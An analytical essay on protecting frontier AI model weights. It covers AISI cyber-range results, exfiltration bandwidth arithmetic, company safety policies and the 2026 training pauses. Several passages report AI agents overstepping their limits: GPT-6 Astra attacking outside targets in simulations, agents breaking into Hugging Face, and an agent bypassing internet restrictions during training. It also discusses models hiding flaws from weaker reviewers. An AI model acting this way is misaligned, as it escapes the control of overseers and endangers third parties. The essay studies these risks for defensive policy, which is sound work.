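AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests on self-contained hacking tasks, such as breaking into a web application. As in the Lyptus study, a task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

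In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

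Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and the test is now almost too easy for them. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI allows just 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are too high to calculate a task length. AISI can't yet tell whether progress has sped up again.

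AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first time a model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI also used to test open models. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

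| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

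With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. The difference on Zero Energy could not.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The network represents a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the office, administrators and researchers. Its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, its machines have automated protection, and administrators have a dedicated workstation. The Last Ones has a built-in route for the attacker, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately left a way into Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

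Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60 per cent less for the same attack. Its fastest run cost around $50.

At these prices, the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows an amateur attacker would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the result carries over to real networks, an unchanged defence that stopped amateurs in 2024 may no longer stop them, and its owner would then have to spend more to stay at SL1.

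Amateurs can't yet buy this ability so easily, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking turned off. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Open models can also be very cheap to run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long attempt at a range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though cheap attempts may not succeed.

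Tests on real products show a smaller jump. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 per cent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are not very reliable. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. AI is clearly making attacks cheaper, but that is weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, who already have 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars.

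### How a simulated network differs from a defended data centre

Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours, and a security team that noticed it in that time could have cut it off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's warning that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

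In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as acknowledging that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The next version of the range will test models that start outside the network separately from models that start inside it.

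Other differences make the range harder to break into than a real company's network. Real companies have old machines they've forgotten about, careless staff and years of exceptions to their own rules. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. Help Net Security also says AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

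A data centre built to the draft SL5 standard would differ far more from these ranges. To win at Zero Energy, a model had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password only a few bytes long. Someone stealing model weights would have to reach an isolated enclave and then get terabytes out through a deliberately slow connection. The Astra models also solved the range partly by building and repairing their own tools, which an enclave that runs only signed code should prevent. None of the ranges includes a bribed engineer or a tampered chip, which a state might prefer to hacking.

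So these results are a good reason to improve ordinary company security, which also protects the weights at most AI companies, but they are weak evidence about whether SL5 has become harder to reach.

### Finding and repairing flaws

The same skills are useful for defence. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that repair software. The organisers planted 70 flaws in the test software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists together found 54, or 77 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43, at $152 per fix.

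That is much cheaper than an engineer's time, and AI models have improved a lot since. But seven teams together left 27 of the 70 flaws unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. A defender that finds three-quarters of its flaws therefore reduces its risk by less than three-quarters, unless the attacker tends to find the same flaws.

AISI staff later spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one in the cloud setup that allowed attackers to impersonate other users. These were real mistakes that competent people had missed, so they are better evidence than planted flaws, but a few finds do not show how many others the models overlooked. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in government cyber defence.

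The rate of false alarms matters as much as the number of flaws found. Suppose a model reports 500 flaws to a company, of which 50 are real, and an engineer takes two hours to check each report. The company spends 1,000 hours, about half a working year, to find 50 flaws. If half the reports were real, it could find the same number in 200 hours. A contest price of $152 per fix is therefore hard to apply to a company's own software without knowing how much checking the reports would need.

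The other is the time between finding a flaw and installing the repair. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days, which makes sense if an attack takes 15 hours. AI can write a patch quickly, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break a service with millions of users. AISI made its repairs on a test copy, where a faulty one would harm nobody. If the flaw is in another company's product, the developer may also have to wait for that company to fix it.

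AI seems weaker at spotting intruders, a job that Zero Energy left out. Simbian, a security vendor, tested current frontier models on real records of network activity, and SecurityBrief reports that they fell well short of defending on their own. A vendor's own test is weak evidence, though, and companies would normally pair the model with a human team.

### When both sides use the same models

Finding a flaw is nearly the same job whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a better AI model helps both defenders and attackers. Majumdar and Chavan model the case where it helps both equally. In their model, the attacker gives up once the product of discovery and repair reaches a threshold, θ, which rises as searching gets cheaper.

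If AI halves the cost of searching for everyone, θ doubles. If repair is no faster than before, the defender then needs twice as much discovery to deter the attacker, but each unit costs half as much, so the total cost is unchanged. If AI also doubled the speed of repair at no extra cost, the defender would need no more discovery than before, and its total cost would halve. Faster repair helps less against the theft of weights, though.

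Protection therefore gets cheaper only if AI helps defenders more than attackers. AI developers have some advantages as defenders. They have the source code of their own software, and they can use a new model on their systems before anyone else has it, without the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests. Haigh estimates that open models are four to six months behind in hacking, so a developer that finds flaws and installs the repairs within that time stays ahead of attackers who depend on open models. It would have less time against a state with good models of its own.

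AISI could test this balance directly by giving each new model a fixed budget to strengthen Zero Energy, then having the same model attack the result. If each generation needed a bigger budget to block its own attacks, protection would be getting more expensive. The existing experiments count networks broken into and flaws found, but they don't measure how the cost of a given level of protection changes, which is necessary to test the argument about delay.

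### What it costs to protect a model while it runs

Some kinds of protection cost a developer money every time its model answers a question. While a model runs, its weights are in the memory of AI chips, often in a data centre that belongs to someone else. Ordinary software stores the weights in a predictable order, so anyone who can read that memory from outside the developer's software may be able to reconstruct the model.

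In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) tested a program that scatters a model's weights around memory and can rearrange them while the model runs. Without it, they reconstructed parts of a model as large as 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. They measured no slowdown in the model's answers, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds for the largest model they tried. At that rate, a 3.6-terabyte model would take an extra 66 minutes to load, a short delay for a model that then runs for weeks.

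The protection has low overhead partly because it is limited. Jain and colleagues assume that the operating system and drivers of the computer running the model are secure. An attacker who takes those over can find out where everything is. The protection is also meant to make theft harder, not impossible. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters (weights), probably far fewer than a frontier model has.

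Confidential computing gives stronger protection but slows the model down. Jain and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 10 to 20 per cent extra delay. If the whole workload took that much longer, a developer with $10 billion of chips would need another $1 billion to $2 billion worth to do the same work. Current versions also leave the weights unencrypted in the chip's main memory, where a thief with physical access might read them.

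This overhead adds to the savings from waiting. It grows in dollars as the developer buys more chips, but not as a share of its spending.

### The arithmetic of a slow connection

The protection a limit on outgoing data gives depends on how long it takes to copy a file out, which is the file's size divided by the permitted bandwidth (the speed at which data may leave). Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes (28.8 trillion bits).

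| Permitted speed | Time to copy 3.6 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.3 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 33 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 11 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 9 years |

A slower connection also gives the developer more time to catch the thief, so a slow connection and good monitoring are each much more useful when combined. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the thief each day, the thief finishes unnoticed 97 per cent of the time at 10 megabits per second and 72 per cent of the time at 1 megabit per second. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, those figures fall to 72 per cent and about 4 per cent.

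But customers need the connection too. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users a day who each receive ten pages of text. That is 3 terabytes a day, almost as much as the model's weights. A single connection fast enough for all those customers would let a thief copy the model in little more than a day.

A developer can get around this by splitting the service. If 1,000 separate groups of machines share the traffic equally, each needs only a thousandth of the speed, and copying the weights from one group takes more than three years. But if each user also receives one image a day, the traffic grows 51-fold and the copying time falls to about 24 days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce the final images or sound, so that mostly text crosses the slow connection.

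In January 2026, Brown and colleagues found that compression shortens the copying time, so a developer should set its limit with a wide margin. They also tested three defences on small models:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, which helped by only 3 to 10 per cent.
- They kept changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. An attacker could partly undo this, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder than recovering one layer.
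- They hid a watermark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training of the model without errors.

They found the watermark the most promising, though they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The watermark can show the developer which site leaked, which helps protect the next model, but it doesn't prevent theft or recover anything stolen. A developer could add any of these defences to a finished model, so none of them needs an early start.

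Progress in AI can help the defender here, because a model ten times larger takes ten times as long to copy through the same connection. But a company whose models have improved that much will probably also have more customers, and will want a faster connection.

### The case for waiting for AI labour

Much security work is tedious. Someone has to read logs, check who still needs access to what, and review every change to important code. Programmers have known for decades how to get rid of whole classes of flaws, by rewriting old software in languages that prevent common memory errors or by proving mathematically that code does what it should. Companies seldom do this for large systems because it takes too many highly paid people too long.

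AI could make careful defensive work cheap. The price of the Zero Energy attack fell by 60 per cent from one model to the next. If the price of defensive work falls in a similar way, the same money would buy far more of it next year than this year, and a company that hires hundreds of security engineers now may be paying for work that a later model could do in a weekend. The strictest security is also needed mainly for models that can do AI research, and, as Shlegeris argued, a developer that has such a model will also have the labour to protect it.

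This is a good argument about the cost of some security work. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, accepts part of it and expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before anyone needs SL5. Waiting saves a developer money and its engineers' attention, but starting now will not normally make the work finish later, because the developer can hand the rest to AI as soon as AI is good enough.

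The money it saves is also limited, because AI labour does little for shielded buildings and chips with security features, which take years for reasons other than a shortage of programmers. If AI can do $300 million of the work in the worked example's $1 billion programme, and makes that part 90 per cent cheaper over three years, the whole programme becomes 27 per cent cheaper over the same period. The worked example assumed a fall of 26 per cent in the first year alone. The slower fall changes one of the example's answers, so that a company with a six-month programme and a model that doubles in value every year should start at once instead of waiting nine months.

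AI Lab Watch sensibly concludes that companies should start with the work AI won't speed up much, and with anything that will let AI do more of the rest later. Good automatic tests are an example of the second kind, because a company that can check AI-written repairs quickly can accept them much faster. The newsletter estimates that a company can't reach SL5 in much less than a couple of years at any reasonable price, but its author says this is an impression from conversations with security people.

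A second problem with waiting is that a developer has to be able to trust the AI that secures its systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra's only task was to complete a hacking evaluation. In some runs it also attacked outside targets through the software they depend on, and it did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour. Another AI system simulated the surroundings, so no real target was harmed, but AI agents have also attacked real organisations during tests.

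A model with permission to rewrite a company's security code could do a lot of damage if it behaved like that, or if an enemy had tampered with it. Even an obedient model would produce a list of the company's unrepaired flaws, which is about the most useful thing a thief could steal. The company would have to protect the model, its instructions and its results before it had the security the model was supposed to build.

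A company can accept a mathematical proof that code is correct from a model it does not trust, because a small program can check the proof. This works only if people have stated correctly what the code should do. Reviewing ordinary code changes is harder, because a skilled programmer can disguise a deliberate flaw as an innocent mistake. An older, weaker model could help with the review, but it may miss flaws that a stronger model has hidden.

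AI labour also leaves a gap in protection, because a model good enough to do years of security work in a few months is worth stealing on its first day and stays exposed until the work is done. If its weights are behind a connection of 10 megabits per second, a thief who is already inside needs 33 days to copy them out. People or earlier models will therefore have to build enough protection beforehand to keep the model safe while it works. The developer can reasonably leave rewriting old software and much of the proving until later, but it needs the slow connection, the monitoring and the physical building from the start.

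## What AI companies have promised, built and paused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy in which they promise stronger security once their models reach certain abilities. METR proposed such policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and eleven of the policies included measures to protect model weights.

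Under these policies, a company that waits for a model to show a dangerous ability needs protection it can put in place within weeks. If the protection takes two years, the company has to start work based on a forecast. Otherwise, when the ability arrives, it must either stop or carry on with less protection than it promised.

### Which abilities trigger which protection

| Company | What the model can do | Protection against theft |
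|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Seriously help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks, or with mass manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4, with a call for the whole field to adopt it |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Security controls, with no attacker named |
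| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same areas | Safeguards during development too, but no details in the April 2025 version |
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard |
| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 (Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry) |
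| Anthropic | Automate or dramatically speed up AI R&D | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring (Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry) |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows RAND's scale most closely, though it adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of specific measures. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but recommends only SL2+ for such a model, which is SL2 with extra defences against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It recommends no more than this because it thinks automated defence could limit the damage from a theft and stricter security would slow innovation.

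Google DeepMind also has a reason to think that a stolen research model is worth less than Aschenbrenner feared. It expects systems of models and working methods to speed up AI research, so the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit. That is probably right for now, but a thief could use a good enough model to build the rest of the system. Much of that system is also code, which is easy to copy.

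OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls while OpenAI develops a model rated High, and further safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards against its dangers during development. For self-improvement, the Critical rating includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI also doesn't name the attackers that its High controls should stop, so those controls are hard to place on RAND's scale.

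Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically target Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with similar resources. SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

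None of the three companies promises SL5, even for AI that could replace the company's own researchers. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft SL5 standard for roughly that case.

Anthropic's trigger for automated R&D may also come late. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and AI plausibly explains much of the increase. In July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. But a model that only keeps a leading company at its old pace could still transform the research of a weaker company that stole it.

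Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. One expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 takes at least a year and a half to two years. If so, a company that wanted SL4 by early 2027 had to start by early to mid-2025.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous ability, but it may choose the specific protections only when the model reaches that ability. Waiting is sensible for protections that can be added quickly, since the threat may have changed by then, but it leaves the choice of a building or a chip far too late.

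### How the promises changed

Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy includes the security controls it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, many of which it already had. More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake model weights to catch intruders. A company can introduce almost all of these controls without new chips or buildings.

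In May 2025, shortly before its ASL-3 standard came into force, Anthropic widened the list of attackers that the standard does not cover. It had previously excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but now excluded any who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

Anthropic made this exception because it saw ASL-3 as mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from getting a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. But the exception covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which may be a large group. An outsider who takes over one of these employees' computers may be able to do whatever the employee can.

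Critics suspect that Anthropic changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one in time. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If they are right, Anthropic hadn't finished the security work by the deadline and lowered the requirement instead of stopping.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that passed a threshold needed the matching safeguards before Anthropic could deploy it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls such rules "if-then" commitments. The company had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards. It no longer promises this unconditionally, because it thinks that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. In December 2025, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, including the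 Anthropic policy that this rewrite later replaced.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of security goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It describes the roadmap's goals as public goals, not "hard commitments". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself whether the argument is good. The criticism of the policy is fair, but the roadmap has dates, so people can at least see when Anthropic misses them.

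In February 2025, Google DeepMind added recommended security levels for particular abilities to its requirements for misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it raised those requirements from SL2 to the stricter SL2+, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### What Anthropic has built

The roadmap is an unusually detailed record of a company attempting security work that takes a long time. In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a very small research environment with extreme security, including isolated networks, a few limited outside connections and physical protection. The company wanted to learn what the environment would require and how much it would slow people down.

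Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company moved the deadline for the first phase, a list of the necessary parts with estimates of cost and time, from 15 May to 30 September. Anthropic had assigned the staff to a long list of ordinary security improvements instead. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

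By October, Anthropic had built prototypes to test how much work such isolation would take and looked at which systems would take longest to change. It had put off the physical security to do other work. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon, and it added goals for the physical security of its data centres because it was building more of its own. If those goals shape the designs before construction, Anthropic can avoid the most expensive kind of retrofit.

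It had also built a tool that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The tool helps detect tampering but does not prevent theft.

Anthropic's decision in May went against the usual advice to start the slowest projects first. It makes sense if ordinary weaknesses are the easiest way for attackers to get in, as in Böhme and Moore's model, and if isolated networks would be ready too late to protect the models that worry Anthropic most. But a long preparation time is a good reason to drop a project only if later models won't need it, and Anthropic's models will presumably still be worth stealing in 2029.

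Even the ordinary improvements may come late. Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027, several months after the earliest date it thinks its models might automate AI research.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read these policies and see when they change, but checking whether a company's security works is much harder. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public risk reports, but it marks where it has done so and shows the full versions to at least 200 employees. Its policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review in other cases, but that review may stay private. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed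 its main procedures, which does not assess whether the resulting security works.

Google DeepMind attacks its own systems to test them, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, its leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Outsiders can therefore tell whether a report came out on time, but not whether a criminal gang could steal the model it describes. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable because a full account of a company's defences would help thieves.

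Voluntary disclosure can still be useful. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, which the company did not have to disclose. He thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, provided the company had not left out the worst.

### Why a company may start too late

Suppose strong security costs a company $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by eight percentage points. A theft would do $10 billion of harm, a fifth of it to the company. The security would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But only $160 million of that harm would fall on the company, so the company is better off waiting.

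If the harm from a theft doubles every year, the company will first find the security worth having in about 11 months. Counting the harm to everyone, it was already worth having almost a year and a half ago. The company will therefore be about two years and four months late, even though it has calculated its own interests correctly. If it bore half the harm, it would be one year late. A long preparation time doesn't change this gap, because it makes both starting dates earlier by the same amount.

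A theft may also stay hidden, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If nobody finds out, customers and investors have no reason to punish the company. Even a company that looks for misuse can miss it for a while. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors had been using models outside their assigned work.

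Spending more on security wins a company few customers if they can't see the difference. In an early statement, *Frontier model security*, Anthropic admitted that security is tempting to neglect when everything is going well.

Competition makes the problem worse. If strong security slows development by 10 per cent, a company that adopts it alone loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. The leading American companies were only weeks apart in early 2026, so that loss could move a company from first place to last among them.

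AI companies have some private reasons to invest early. A company may want to keep its techniques from competitors. If a government eventually demands very strict security, a company that already has the infrastructure would have less to rebuild, and the government may prefer to work with it.

All three companies have left themselves room to do less if their rivals do:

- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.
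- Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models elsewhere.
- Anthropic promises to delay a model past the automated R&D threshold until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it falls behind its competitors' safety, but only if all of them have strong protections.

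There is a good argument for such clauses, since guarding one company's model prevents little harm if a thief can easily steal an equally good one from another company. But if every company used Google DeepMind's rule, they could all stay at SL2 without breaking their policies.

Anthropic's promises to delay will probably rarely apply. The American companies are too close for any to be sure of a significant lead, and none can inspect all the others' security. The most likely situation is that several companies are nearly level and at least one has weak security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases its promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to one.

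Verification would help with all three clauses. A company that can't see its rivals' defences may assume they are weak and relax its own.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to tighten security while their work was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes: the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking.

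OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and the sealed environments in which it runs models, and expanded automated monitoring of the models' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and would introduce safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI compared its response to the security controls it added in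 June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

In late September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported the pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

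The delay from the August pause looks small compared with the delay from years of careful security. If security measures slow work by 10 per cent, they cause more delay than a two-week stop after more than 20 weeks.

But the comparison makes late security work look better than it is. In those two weeks OpenAI made changes to software, permissions and monitoring, which can be done quickly, but it did not reach SL5, and it had to pause again about a month later. Anthropic could likewise reassign its 150 engineers at short notice, but a shielded building takes far longer to construct. The pauses are weak evidence about the slow measures, which supporters of early investment worry about most.

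The companies paused in response to their models' hacking ability and to agents that took unauthorised actions, not because someone had stolen weights. Some defences, such as tight limits on outside connections, help against both theft and runaway agents. But nobody has measured what it would have cost to build these defences earlier, or whether doing so would have prevented the pauses.

The pauses also don't show that adding security late is getting more expensive. Showing that would require comparing them with similar work done earlier.

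They do suggest that a company can slow down briefly without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI released Astra within a week of restarting its largest run, though it was somewhat lucky that Anthropic was pausing some of its own work that same summer.

### Does strict security slow safety research?

Some AI safety researchers object that strict security would slow their research as well as work on making AI more capable. It might slow safety research more. Much current safety research involves testing the best available model to see how it behaves and whether it can evade supervision, and fewer people can do this if only a few are allowed to use that model.

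Researchers would also wait longer for permission to run experiments. Studying a model's inner workings can produce a lot of data about its weights, and researchers could not take that data out of a secure network. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and might not be able to use the newest models as assistants.

The usual reply is that a company can prepare its security measures first and switch on the restrictions later. An example with made-up numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals. In a year, it will stop improving its models and use its whole lead for safety research. The model that thieves want will exist only for the last two months of that year, and its theft would eliminate the lead. Strict security prevents the theft but slows safety research by 30 per cent and other research by 10 per cent.

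| What the company does | Months of safety work during the year | Months of safety work during the lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict security, and no theft | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| No strict security, and a theft | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Strict security all year | 8.4 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| Strict security from the last two months onwards | 11.4 | 4.1 | 15.5 |

If the company works under strict security all year, it does slightly less safety research than if it lets someone steal the model, so the objection is serious. If it has prepared in advance, it does much more, and strict security is worthwhile for safety research alone if the chance of theft without it is above about 42 per cent. Counting the other harms from a theft would lower that threshold.

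Being ready doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the restrictions apply just when the most dangerous model exists and people most need to study it. A company could design its secure site around safety research, with enough space and computing power inside for the people who need direct access to the model. Knowing how large the slowdown really is would also help. Anthropic built its prototypes partly to measure this, but its October update gives no figure.

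### Rules for every company

A rule that applied to every American company would address some of the reasons for starting late. If all of them had to accept the same 10 per cent slowdown, none would fall behind the others because of it. They would still lose 1.2 months a year to a foreign rival that did not slow down, which is a substantial part of a six-to-eight-month lead.

Current laws do not set a common standard. As quoted by METR, California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets them write it themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in response to this law and the EU's code of practice for AI models. Laws like California's make it harder for companies to break promises quietly, but may also encourage them to promise less.

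Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. Until then, standards organisations and auditors could do some of this work voluntarily. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that governments should have the power to block or deter dangerous releases. In October 2026 the company set itself deadlines for two more proposals, one on giving independent evaluators deeper access, due in December, and one on controlling the pace of AI development, due in January 2027.

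Certification could solve part of the verification problem. An inspector could examine a company's defences in private and publish only the security level they meet, which would show customers and rivals how good the security is without revealing to thieves how it works. Companies would then know whether the conditions in one another's policies applied. Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, which would make protection cheaper.

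Inspections will be difficult at the highest security levels because the SL5 standard that inspectors would use is still an early draft. Inspections at SL3 could begin sooner, since RAND's experts disagreed much less about what it requires.

The government could announce a rule for the stricter levels a few years before it takes effect. Chip makers and builders would then know what their customers would need, and no company would gain much by waiting for others to go first.

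## Reported thefts, leaks and intrusions

Companies would have little reason to pay for strict security if nobody tried to steal AI models, and few thefts are publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no company or government appears to have confirmed one since.

### Why silence is weak evidence

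Thefts can take a long time to become public. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying the company's AI secrets in May 2022, and the public first heard about it in March 2024, more than 21 months later. If a theft of weights took as long to become public, the December 2025 finding would cover only thefts that began before about March 2024, when most of the models that people now worry about did not exist.

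Companies don't always disclose intrusions. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that argues for stricter protection of the models companies use internally. The public learned of the break-in only in mid-2024. OpenAI knew about this one, but companies can't report thefts they don't notice.

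Suppose someone estimates a 30 per cent chance that a thief has taken a leading model's weights, and thinks one in five such thefts would be publicly known by now. The lack of reports should then lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent. If four in five would be known, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. The four-in-five assumption is reasonable for amateurs, who tend to post what they take, but not for an intelligence agency.

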